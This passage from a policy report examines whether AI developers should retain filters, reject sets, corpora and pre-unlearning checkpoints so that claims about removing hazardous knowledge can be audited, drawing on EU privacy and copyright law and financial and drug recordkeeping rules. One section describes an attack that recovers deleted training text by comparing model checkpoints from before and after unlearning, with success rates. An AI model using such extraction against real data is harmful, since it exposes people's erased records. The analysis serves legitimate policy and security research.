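3. The first and third holders can work out the slope, (19 − 11) ÷ (3 − 1) = 4, and then the key, 11 − 4 = 7.
4. One holder alone can't find the key, because lines with every possible starting value pass through a single point.

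Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic in which values wrap around like hours on a clock, so no one can learn anything from a single point.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing their share of the key within ten years, independently of the others. If any three of five shares are enough to recover the key, the chance of losing it permanently is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key holder. If all five shares were necessary, it would be 41%. The holders could include the developer, a regulator and an outside custodian, so that no single organization could open the file. Once the file is open, the model is as easy to copy as any other, so testing should take place on an isolated machine.

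The developer could also delete the checkpoint saved before the hazardous knowledge was removed, and keep the starting weights, data, code and settings needed to recreate it. This makes sense if the last training stage was a short tuning run. If the hazardous knowledge came from pretraining, an auditor would have to repeat the pretraining, which would cost many millions of dollars, and the stored data would still include the hazardous text.

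A recipe is also hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a company's methods are generally spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, rather than held in a single file like its weights. For the same reason, a developer could easily lose part of a recipe over ten years as employees leave.

The last option is to delete the dangerous records after an audit. An outside auditor would rerun the filter, read samples of the reject set, test the model before and after unlearning, and record the hash of every file. The developer would then destroy the checkpoint and the reject set and keep the auditor's report. The report would answer the questions that the auditor thought to ask, but nobody could test the deleted files to answer new ones.

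Later researchers may have better questions for testing a model. Suppose an auditor had tested a model before and after unlearning with the WMDP biology questions in 2024, and the developer had then deleted the earlier checkpoint. In 2025 *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model can get many of those questions right without any knowledge of biology. If the auditor had saved the model's answer to each question, researchers could have rescored the test using only the more reliable questions. But without the checkpoint, they couldn't have tested the earlier model with new questions.

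### The case for deletion

A developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model so that nobody can use it, but a stored checkpoint that still contains the knowledge keeps it usable for ten more years. If the chance of theft were 1% a year, it would be almost 10% over ten years. If 20 developers each stored one such checkpoint with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one would be stolen over that period would be about 87%. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and copies could spread indefinitely.

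The risk may also grow with time. The protection has to work every year against attackers who keep improving, and a developer may lose interest in guarding a product it no longer sells. The argument is particularly strong for an open-weight model, because removal may be its only lasting safeguard and the archive would hold the one version without it. The developer would be keeping this risky archive for an audit that may never happen. The EU's code of practice also lets a developer stop protecting weights once it has securely deleted them.

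These are good reasons to delete a checkpoint that a developer can't protect properly, but they are weaker if the developer already guards models with the same dangerous knowledge. Many commercial models are built to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge is still in their weights, which are stored on servers that handle public requests. Keeping an old checkpoint on an encrypted drive in the same company's vault adds comparatively little risk. It adds more if the developer has removed the knowledge from all its other models.

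Deleting the checkpoint from before unlearning also carries safety risks. If unlearning failed, a released open-weight model may already give the public much of the dangerous knowledge. The earlier checkpoint would help investigators measure how much of it remained and researchers develop a better unlearning method. A promise to delete is also hard to verify, and a forgotten copy on an ordinary server would be more dangerous than a registered one in secure storage.

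The case for deletion applies mainly to the pre-removal checkpoint, the unfiltered twin and the reject set. It gives developers little reason to delete the filtered corpus or the logs, and only a weak one to delete the filter, which costs about 12 cents to store for ten years. Keeping the checkpoint makes sense if the developer can guard it at least as well as its most capable current model. If it can't, deleting the checkpoint after an outside audit is safer than keeping it poorly protected.

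## Do privacy and copyright law allow the records to be kept?

A training corpus taken from the web contains personal data about millions of people and copies of works that belong to others, so a developer may have no right to keep it even if it can afford to store and guard it. In the EU, a developer can probably justify keeping a corpus for an audit for a few years under privacy law, but its case would be much stronger if a statute required the archive. It is less clear whether copyright law allows a developer to keep the corpus. The filter and the logs raise few problems under either body of law, because they contain little personal data and hardly any copyrighted text.

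### Storage limitation and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public, and storing such information counts as processing it. Article 5(1)(e) allows an organization to keep the information in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The article sets no fixed period, so the organization has to choose one and justify it. It allows longer storage only for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. A developer might use this exception for an archive devoted to safety research, but keeping evidence for a regulator is a different purpose.

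Processing also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 and keeps the corpus. In 2029 a man asks the developer to erase a web page about his old bankruptcy from the corpus.

If an EU law required the developer to keep the corpus for ten years, that obligation would be the legal basis for keeping the personal data in it. People whose data it contains couldn't object under Article 21 of the GDPR, which doesn't apply to processing on this basis. Article 17(3)(b) would also rule out erasure for as long as the duty lasted. The obligation has to come from the law of the EU or a member state, so a US statute, a contract or a promise in the developer's safety framework would not be enough.

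A developer that keeps the corpus voluntarily will probably have to rely on its "legitimate interest" in proving its claim about what it removed. If the corpus includes a page about a man's bankruptcy, he can then object, and the developer must show compelling grounds that outweigh his interests. The developer would probably have to delete the page, even though it could argue that the archive as a whole matters for safety, because the page is of almost no use for checking a weapons filter.

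Article 17(3)(e) makes another exception for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A developer facing a lawsuit or an investigation has a good case for using it. A developer that expects no particular claim could point out that the Commission has at least five years to impose a fine for a misleading description of a filter. That argument is weaker, because almost any organization could use it to keep everything for as long as someone might sue. A US court's preservation order would support using this exception, but it isn't an obligation under EU law.

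Apart from two articles, the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act's ten-year duties cover only documents, so they don't create a legal obligation to keep the training data.

### Guidance from regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) deals with the claim that a model is anonymous, meaning that people are very unlikely to get anyone's personal data out of it. This claim resembles a removal claim. The board advises regulators to check the developer's documentation, which should ideally include the web addresses of the sources, the protective measures for each source, and reports on who tested the model, when and how. If a regulator still can't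 confirm that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Developers therefore have to prove such claims, but the board's list includes only documents, not the dataset. Regulators can order a developer that processed data unlawfully to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself, so an archive might not last as long as planned.

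Under the opinion, an organization can rely on legitimate interest only if the interest is "real and present, not speculative" and there is no less intrusive way of pursuing it. An archive kept for an audit that nobody has planned might fail the first condition. A developer would have a better case if it had already hired an auditor or promised regular audits in a published framework.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, says in *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) that developers should normally delete training data when they no longer need it for everyday development. They may keep some of it for maintenance, which can include audits and measurements of bias. Keeping data for longer may be justified if general documentation or statistics wouldn't achieve a similar result. Developers must keep only what is necessary, store it separately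 from the working data and give it extra protection. They can keep it for several years if the risk to people is small.

A developer that claims to have removed hazardous text from its training data could make a good case for keeping the data itself, because documentation can't reveal the text that a filter missed and a random sample can't rule out a large number of hazardous documents. The CNIL might reply that the developer could at least delete pages with no connection to biology or weapons, but an auditor looking for a hazard that nobody recognized in 2026 can't know in advance which pages won't be needed.

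Keeping the reject set is harder to justify under the same guidance. The CNIL wants companies that collect data from the web to delete irrelevant data as soon as they identify it, and a filter identifies text that the developer doesn't want. The developer could argue that the rejected text is relevant to a second purpose, checking the filter, and would be wise to write down that purpose before running the filter.

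### Changes in 2026

The AI part of the EU's digital omnibus package is now law, but the data part is not. The AI part appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026)). It added Article 4a to the AI Act. This article allows developers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The permission used to cover only high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that legislators extended it to all AI systems and models but rejected the Commission's proposal to loosen the strict necessity test.

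Article 4a requires developers to delete the sensitive data they used to test a model for bias, which is the opposite of a retention duty. If a developer says it corrected a hiring model's bias against an ethnic group, an auditor can't repeat the original test because the data is gone. The auditor would have to collect new data and might get a different result for reasons unrelated to the correction. Article 4a doesn't apply to weapons filters, but it shows that legislators were willing to give up some verification to protect sensitive data.

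The part on data would amend the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026, and Parliament plans to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Council's Article 88 bis would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI, while people keep their right to object. This would make a voluntary archive's legal basis somewhat safer if keeping evidence counts as part of development or operation, but it wouldn't by itself extend how long the data may be kept.

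*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that the article goes much further and would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically. It also argues that the article's reference to the right to object adds nothing to existing law. If so, the article would easily cover a developer's audit archive, along with nearly everything else.

Another rule in the Council's text could make audits harder. It would allow sensitive data in a training set only if the data were there incidentally, and a developer that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). An auditor's search for documents about pathogens would almost certainly find some patients' medical details. The developer would then have to delete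 these from the archive, and an outside auditor might count as a third party who isn't allowed to see them.

All of this could still change. The Council's draft rejected the article on AI in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but the Council accepted the article in October.

### Copyright

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organizations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 3(2) lets them keep their copies, with appropriate security, for scientific research, "including for the verification of research results". Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, unless the owner of a work has reserved the right to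 mine it. Those who rely on Article 4 can keep copies only "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining", under Article 4(2).

A developer could argue that an audit archive fits Article 4(2), because rerunning a filter over a corpus is automated analysis that generates information. A German case gives this argument some support. LAION, a nonprofit that builds image datasets, downloaded a photographer's picture to check by computer whether it matched its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court held in 2024 that this was text and data mining, and the city's higher court dismissed the photographer's appeal in December 2025. Checking a caption this way is quite similar to checking a document with a classifier.

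The argument against is probably stronger. The legislators mentioned verification in Article 3 and left it out of Article 4, which suggests they didn't want commercial companies to keep copies for that purpose. Section 44b of Germany's copyright act, the German version of Article 4, explicitly requires companies to delete copies they no longer need for mining. If a company could keep a corpus just because it might mine it again, it would never have to delete anything. Even on the developer's reading, the exception might not cover experts who read samples of the text themselves, because that isn't automated.

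Handing the archive to a university wouldn't necessarily help. Article 3(2) covers copies that a research organization made under Article 3, not copies it received from a company. The directive also excludes organizations under a company's decisive influence if the company gets preferential access to their results. A university could make its own crawl at the same time as the developer, but the two crawls would differ.

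Another EU copyright directive, from 2001, allows member states to permit copying for public security or for the proper performance of administrative and judicial proceedings. In countries that have adopted it, this exception could cover a copy that a regulator needs for an open case. Like the GDPR's exception for legal claims, it is most useful after a dispute has begun, and by then the developer may already have deleted the corpus.

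Copyright may also apply to the checkpoints. In November 2025, in a case brought by the music rights organization GEMA against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that a model that had memorized song lyrics contained copies of them, and that the text-and-data-mining exception didn't cover those copies. But a week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had found that under UK law an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the pictures. If other EU courts follow the Munich ruling, a developer could need permission to keep a checkpoint saved before weapons knowledge was removed, if that checkpoint can reproduce protected text. The released model would usually have the same problem, since removing weapons knowledge doesn't remove song lyrics.

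Nicola Lucchi's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, argues that legislators didn't design the exception for training generative models. If the exception doesn't cover training, it is unlikely to cover an archive of the training data.

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which has no fixed rule on retention. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge treated building a permanent library as a separate use from training and noted that Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them again. A developer that kept a corpus for audits would therefore need to justify the archive separately. A locked archive that is used only for audits and doesn't replace sales would have a better chance of qualifying as fair use than a general library, particularly if the developer had obtained the works lawfully.

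None of these rulings decides whether a developer can keep copies for an audit. A legislature that wanted developers to keep their corpora could remove the doubt by adding a copyright exception to the retention duty.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Some material is illegal for a developer to keep. In 2022 LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organizations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection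 organizations.

LAION had distributed only links, but a developer that downloaded the child sexual abuse images would have had copies. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, and a company generally can't defend itself by saying that it was preserving evidence. The developer therefore can't lawfully keep an exact archive of the training set. It has to remove the images, so the archive no longer matches the data the model learned from.

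Thiel's method suggests how to keep some of the evidence. He compared fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection center with the authority to handle such material checked the matches. These fingerprints still match after someone resizes a picture. A developer could report the images, delete them, and keep the fingerprints with the date of deletion. An auditor could later confirm that known images were gone and see how many there had been. But the auditor couldn't check whether the developer had also deleted lawful pictures by mistake, or had used the deletion to hide the removal of something else.

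A statute can create a narrow exception. Under US law, an online service that reports such material to the national clearinghouse must preserve the contents of its report for a year, so that police can investigate.

A reject set from a weapons filter could cause a similar problem in some countries. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Ordinary biology papers are unlikely to qualify, but a bomb-making manual from an extremist website might. Academic research counts as a reasonable excuse under the act, but the act doesn't mention keeping files for an auditor. A developer might persuade a court that safety auditing is also reasonable, but getting legal advice before storing the files would be safer.

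### What a pair of checkpoints can reveal

A developer may use unlearning to remove personal records as well as hazardous knowledge. Gulati and Wunder found that someone who has the models from before and after a deletion can often identify the deleted records. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) also recovered some of the deleted text, even when the later model was retrained without the records, a method researchers often treat as the best possible deletion.

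Researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on several text collections, then repeated each fine-tuning without 10% of the data. An attacker who knew the beginning of a deleted record tried to reproduce the rest by looking for words that the original model favored more than the retrained one. The table shows how often this recovered the rest exactly for a collection of BBC news articles.

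| What the attacker had | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Later model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Earlier model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

The test used 1,000 invented medical records and assumed that the attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker's success rate was zero with the later model alone, 14% with the earlier model alone and 21% with both.

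Nearly all of the risk for Llama2-7B came from the earlier model alone, whereas for Phi-1.5 adding the second model more than doubled the risk. Wu and colleagues found that the advantage of having both models shrank as the earlier model memorized more, because more of the text could then be extracted from that model alone.

They also tried two defenses. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted reduced the leak only slightly, so a developer can't count on ordinary updates between the two checkpoints to hide the deleted records. Adding random noise during training worked better but badly damaged the model.

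These conditions favor an attacker. The models were trained on each record two or three times in a short fine-tuning run, and the attacker usually knew half of the text. A large model trained on a page only once, among trillions of words, would probably memorize much less of it. But if the developer publishes the later model's weights, a thief would need to steal only the archived checkpoint to have both.

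Whether a developer may keep the checkpoint from before unlearning depends largely on why the data was removed. If patients had asked the developer to erase their records, keeping the earlier checkpoint would partly defeat the erasure. Regulators might also treat that checkpoint as personal data, since the EDPB holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. If the developer removed papers about pathogens, comparing the checkpoints would mostly reveal those papers, which is a security risk but exposes little personal information beyond the authors' names. Other people's data would be in both checkpoints, so deleting the earlier one wouldn't protect them. A developer who has to do both kinds of unlearning should therefore complete the erasure requests first, remove the papers in a separate step, and keep only the checkpoint made in between.

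### Ways to reduce the exposure

A developer can lower the privacy and copyright risks by keeping less than the original files, but each way of doing this limits what an auditor can later check.

| What the developer keeps | What an auditor can still check | What becomes uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | Whether a document obtained elsewhere was in the corpus | What else the corpus contained and what the filter missed |
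| Classifier scores and extracted features | Whether the developer applied its stated threshold to the recorded scores | Whether the scores were right, and what a better classifier would find |
| Pseudonymised text | Most of what the corpus said, including with new search tools | Exact reruns of the filter or the training, and cases where names matter |
| Original files under sealed access | Everything, for those allowed in | Whether the auditor was right, for everyone else |

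Keeping only hashes solves most of the copyright problem, because nobody can read a work from its hash. It doesn't always solve the privacy problem. One modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within seconds and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before hashing it. If a person later asks for erasure, the developer deletes the document and its random number but keeps the hash. An auditor can then still use the hash tree to verify all the other documents and count the missing ones. The auditor can't tell whether a missing document was a page about a bankruptcy or instructions for growing a pathogen.

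The CNIL suggests keeping only extracted features when storing the source data would be problematic. For a filter, these could be the numbers the classifier computed from each document. This might satisfy a privacy regulator, but the auditor would have to accept the developer's measurements of text that no longer exists.

Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes. Changing a name can slightly change a classifier's score, so a document that passed the original filter might fail a rerun. The developer can avoid this by replacing the names before filtering the data and training the model. The archive would then match the training data, and an auditor would lose nothing. The EDPB suggests this replacement as one safeguard and considers it particularly suitable when the personal details don't matter, as in training a language model. However, software misses some names. If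 a corpus contained a billion names and the software found 98% of them, 20 million would remain. A description such as "the mayor's youngest daughter" can also identify someone without a name.

The Council's proposed Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as outside the GDPR for a third party that can't identify the people in it. KIberblick notes that anyone who processes the data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. That would normally include a custodian storing files for a developer, even if it didn't hold the key to the pseudonyms. An independent custodian without the key might fall outside the GDPR if it had its own legal duty to hold the archive, because it might not be processing the data on another's behalf.

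Sealed access preserves the most evidence but also leaves the most legal risk, because the developer still has the personal data and the copyrighted works, however well it guards them. Strict limits on access would help the developer show a privacy regulator that its interest in keeping the data outweighs the risk to people, but they wouldn't make keeping an audit archive count as text and data mining under copyright law.

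## What do financial recordkeeping rules show?

For decades, stockbrokers in the United States have had to keep their business records for fixed periods, and since 2021 regulators have fined financial firms billions of dollars for gaps in their records. A duty to keep artefacts can therefore work in practice. But for the closest financial equivalents of filters and AI models, which are the code of trading algorithms and banks' statistical models, regulators have mostly accepted descriptions instead of the artefacts themselves.

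### Brokers' records

A broker handles other people's money and could hide a loss or theft by altering or destroying its records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, makes this harder. The rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep their ledgers and daily trading records for at least six years and their business communications for at least three. Brokers must also give SEC staff copies promptly on request.

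Electronic files are easier than paper to alter without leaving a trace, so the SEC used to require brokers to store them in a write-once, non-erasable format. The SEC (2022) amended the rule to also allow systems that keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. If an employee changes the price of a trade from $40 to $50, the system must record the change, when it was made and who made it, and be able to re-create the original. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) describes this option as an update to reflect two decades of advances in recordkeeping technology.

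An AI developer could keep a filter version, its logs and a corpus in write-once storage or in a system with an audit trail. A corpus is far larger than a ledger, but storage is cheap. Erasure is a harder problem, because a corpus contains other people's data, some of which the developer may later have to erase. Write-once storage doesn't allow this, and a text hasn't really been erased if the audit trail can re-create it. Brokers hold personal data too, but most of it concerns their own customers, and the law requires them to keep it. A similar rule for training data would need an exception that let developers erase a document and keep only its hash, with the date and reason for the erasure.

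Training data also lacks an outside check that financial records have. An investigator who doubts a broker's ledger can compare it with the other party's records of the trade or with a bank statement, but normally nobody outside the developer has a copy of the training corpus. Neither write-once storage nor a hash commitment would show that the model had learned from that corpus.

One clause of Rule 17a-4 covers a problem much like that of filter versions. Brokers run software that searches customers' accounts for unusual activity, and they must either keep the resulting reports for 18 months or reproduce them on request. If a broker has changed its software and can't reproduce an old report in its original format, it can run the new software on the old data, but it must explain every change that affected the report. If the new software can't reproduce the report at all, the broker must supply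 the parameters it used at the time.

By analogy, a developer could delete the data a filter removed if it kept the unfiltered data and the filter needed to rebuild the deleted set. The filter's parameters alone would not be enough to support a claim that data was removed, because a score threshold is of little use without the classifier that produced the scores.

The rule also requires a company that stores a broker's records to sign an undertaking about the SEC's access to them. The version for cloud providers includes a promise not to obstruct the SEC or a trustee who is liquidating the broker. A broker that leaves the business must keep its records for the rest of the required period. Similar clauses in an AI law could keep a developer's records available after the developer goes bankrupt.

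### The messaging fines

The three-year period for communications applies to messages about a broker's "business as such". In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million for failing to keep employees' business messages, many sent from personal phones. Similar cases followed against banks, brokers and investment advisers. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, an average of about $24 million per action. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US derivatives markets, imposed more than $1 billion in separate penalties.

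To win these cases, the SEC didn't have to prove what the missing messages said. The same approach would suit removal claims, because a regulator could fine a developer for failing to keep a filter without proving that the developer's claim was false.

The SEC has since changed its policy. It announced its last major group of messaging settlements in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). In April 2026, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC wrote that it had identified "no direct investor harm" in the messaging cases and had misallocated resources by bringing them. Nicodemus (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritize cases about messaging alone.

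The rule hasn't changed, and the SEC has refused to undo old settlements. In February 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let the SEC pursue the broker Arete Wealth Management over unsaved text messages, writing that "the rules say what they say". Choe and Patrone also note that FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, fined another firm $750,000 for a messaging violation in January 2026. In *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, Jarvis (2025) cites experts who say the large fines improved firms' recordkeeping and firms still feel pressure to comply.

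The industry mainly complains that the rule covers too much. For years firms applied it to relatively formal communications, but the SEC extended it to almost any business-related text message. Two commissioners dissented in a September 2024 case and wrote that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance". The firm in that case had been working on the problem for at least 16 years. According to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025), the securities industry's trade association asked the SEC to limit the duty to messages with clients that substantively concern investments.

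A law that required AI developers to keep "all records relating to training" would cause the same dispute, because engineers produce many test runs, temporary files and chat messages. A short list of artefacts to keep for each released model would be easier to follow and enforce.

### Shredding at Arthur Andersen

In October 2001, as the SEC began to investigate the energy company Enron, employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron documents. One of the firm's lawyers had reminded them of its document policy, which called for discarding papers not needed for the final audit file. The shredding stopped in November, after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena.

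A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The court also noted that telling employees to follow a valid document policy is normally not wrong, even if the policy keeps information from the government.

Prosecutors had charged Arthur Andersen with persuading others to destroy documents, because the law they used didn't cover people who shredded papers on their own initiative. Congress closed this gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under Section 1519 of the federal criminal code, anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, faces up to 20 years in prison. Section 1520 requires auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for five years,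 with up to ten years in prison for knowing and willful violations.

Section 1519 also applies outside finance. Suppose a developer discovers that its biology filter failed, expects the FTC to investigate its safety claims, and deletes the reject set to hide the failure. The people responsible could face prosecution even though no law had required them to keep the file. A saved file would probably qualify as a "record" or a "tangible object". In 2015 the Supreme Court held that undersized fish a captain had ordered thrown overboard were not "tangible objects" under the statute, because the term covers only objects used to record or preserve information.

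If the developer deleted the same file on a regular schedule with no investigation in mind, it would not break Section 1519, because prosecutors must prove intent to obstruct. The deleted file may be part of the evidence they need. Under Section 1520, they must prove only that the auditor knowingly and willfully failed to keep the papers. An AI law modeled only on Section 1519 would not cover most routine deletion. Section 1519 also covers only federal matters, so an investigation under California's or New York's frontier law would depend on the state's own rules on destroying evidence.

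### The auditor's file

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress directed the board to require auditors to keep documentation for at least seven years "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached", according to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*. The current standard is *AS 1215*.

An audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Auditors have to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions. An oral explanation alone can't make up for missing evidence.

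The auditor must complete the audit file within 14 days of releasing its report. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the SEC, and the PCAOB is applying the shorter limit to the largest firms first. After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file. Auditors can add material, but they must record the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it.

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue for mandatory AI audits by professional auditors, with established standards and government oversight. The PCAOB's documentation standard would fit such a system well. A developer's statement that it "filtered CBRN content with a classifier" would be too vague to pass the experienced-auditor test. If two of five tests suggested that unlearning had failed, the developer or its auditor would have to keep those results along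 with the favorable ones.

The deadline would be particularly useful. A developer that published a removal claim on March 1 would have until March 15 to complete its file, including the filter version and the hashes of the corpus and checkpoints. Engineers would probably still have the right files then, and nobody would yet have a reason to replace them.

However, an audit file often identifies the evidence without containing it. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor checks every 40th invoice, starting with number 452, and records only that selection rule. A later reviewer can find the same invoices if the company has kept them. An AI auditor could list the hashes of the documents it read, but the list would be of little use if the developer had deleted the corpus. A rule like the PCAOB's would therefore work only if the developer also had a retention duty, which the Illinois audit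 law doesn't impose.

### Trading algorithms

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell and recovered very quickly, partly because of automated trading. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. A technician had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, and an old function on that server sent out millions of unintended orders. A company might make the same mistake with a data filter, running the current version on most of its machines and an old one on the rest. The name of the current version would then not fully describe how the company had filtered its data.

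In the EU, the MiFID II rules on financial markets have applied to algorithmic trading since 2018. High-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of every order they place, including canceled ones, for five years. Firms must record each material change to their trading software, including the date, what changed, and who made and approved it. When a firm reports a trade to regulators, it must identify the algorithm that made the decision, using a name unique to that code or strategy.

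AI developers could easily adopt this system. Each filtering run would have an identifier for the exact filter version, and a change log would connect the versions. But MiFID II doesn't expressly require a firm to keep the code of an algorithm it no longer uses. Regulators can demand a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits and tests, so the rules are closer to requiring firms to describe an algorithm than to keep it.

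The CFTC tried to go further in December 2015 by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Trading firms would have had to keep a repository of all the code they used in live trading. According to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*, the repository would also have shown who made each material change, when, and why. CFTC staff could have inspected the code on request.

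Trading firms make money from strategies their competitors don't know, and their source code contains those strategies. The FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, called access to source code without a subpoena the most contentious issue in the proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) pointed out that hackers had recently breached the government's personnel agency and that firms would have had no way to dispute a demand for their code.

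In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the CFTC offered a compromise. Staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call", an order to hand over information, and the commissioners would have had to vote to approve either one. Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT* reports that the revised rule would have covered only about 120 firms. The industry still objected, and the CFTC voted three to two in 2020 to withdraw the whole proposal.

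In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority ruled out making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the idea "likely unconstitutional". Chairman Heath Tarbert also objected to the proposal's fixed list of risk controls, which dated from 2015 and would not have kept up with technology. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but thought others were worth saving. The CFTC replaced the proposal with its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), which requires exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions but doesn't require trading firms to keep a code repository.

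Commenters had objected both to the duty to preserve code and to the government's access to it, but the commission said it withdrew the rule because of issues with access, registration and the detailed risk controls. The retention duty failed with them. Lawmakers who want AI developers to keep filters and checkpoints might therefore do better to pass the retention duty separately and leave access to subpoenas or court orders, at least at first.

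The industry's security argument would be stronger for a pre-removal checkpoint, because its theft could harm the public as well as the firm that made it. That risk is another reason for inspectors to examine the checkpoint on site.

### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose in a crisis, and a faulty or misused model can cost them a lot of money. In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to have independent experts challenge their models. They also told banks to document each model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, and to keep an inventory that included recently retired models.

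A developer could apply the same standards to a filter. An investigator in 2030 could then use an inventory of retired filters to find out which version was in use in 2026. The inventory would only list the filters, though, and the guidance did not call for banks to store a working copy of each retired model, the way drug companies keep physical samples of their products.

Regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance on April 17, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has two sentences on documentation, which describe it as helpful but no longer mention readers unfamiliar with the model. Its inventory section covers models under development or in use, but not retired ones. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following the guidance, though they can still act if poor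 model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

The new guidance also notes that a bank that buys a model may never receive the code, data or methods behind it. Many companies that build products on another developer's language model are in the same position, so a retention duty has to apply to the original developer.

The guidance excludes generative AI, including large language models, on the grounds that it is new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, another banking regulator, announces a planned request for information on how banks use AI.

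## What do drug-industry recordkeeping rules show?

US law requires drug manufacturers to keep samples of every batch as well as the paperwork about it. A laboratory that compares a generic drug with the original must keep samples of both, so that an inspector with doubts can repeat the test. The rules on who holds the samples came out of a scandal in the late 1980s, when several companies passed off other firms' drugs as their own. Most AI law has no comparable duty to keep the material itself as well as records about it.

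| Rule | What does it cover? | Who holds it? | Minimum period | Description or artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.170 (US) | Samples of active ingredients and finished drugs | Manufacturer | Usually 1 year after the drug expires | Artefact |
| 21 CFR 211.180 (US) | Production, control and distribution records for each batch | Manufacturer | Usually 1 year after the batch expires | Description |
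| 21 CFR 320.38 and 320.63 (US) | Samples of the drugs compared in a bioequivalence study | Whoever ran the study | 5 years after approval | Artefact |
| 21 CFR 58.195 (US) | Documents, raw data and specimens from nonclinical studies | Laboratory archive | Usually 2 years after approval or 5 years after submission, whichever is shorter | Both |
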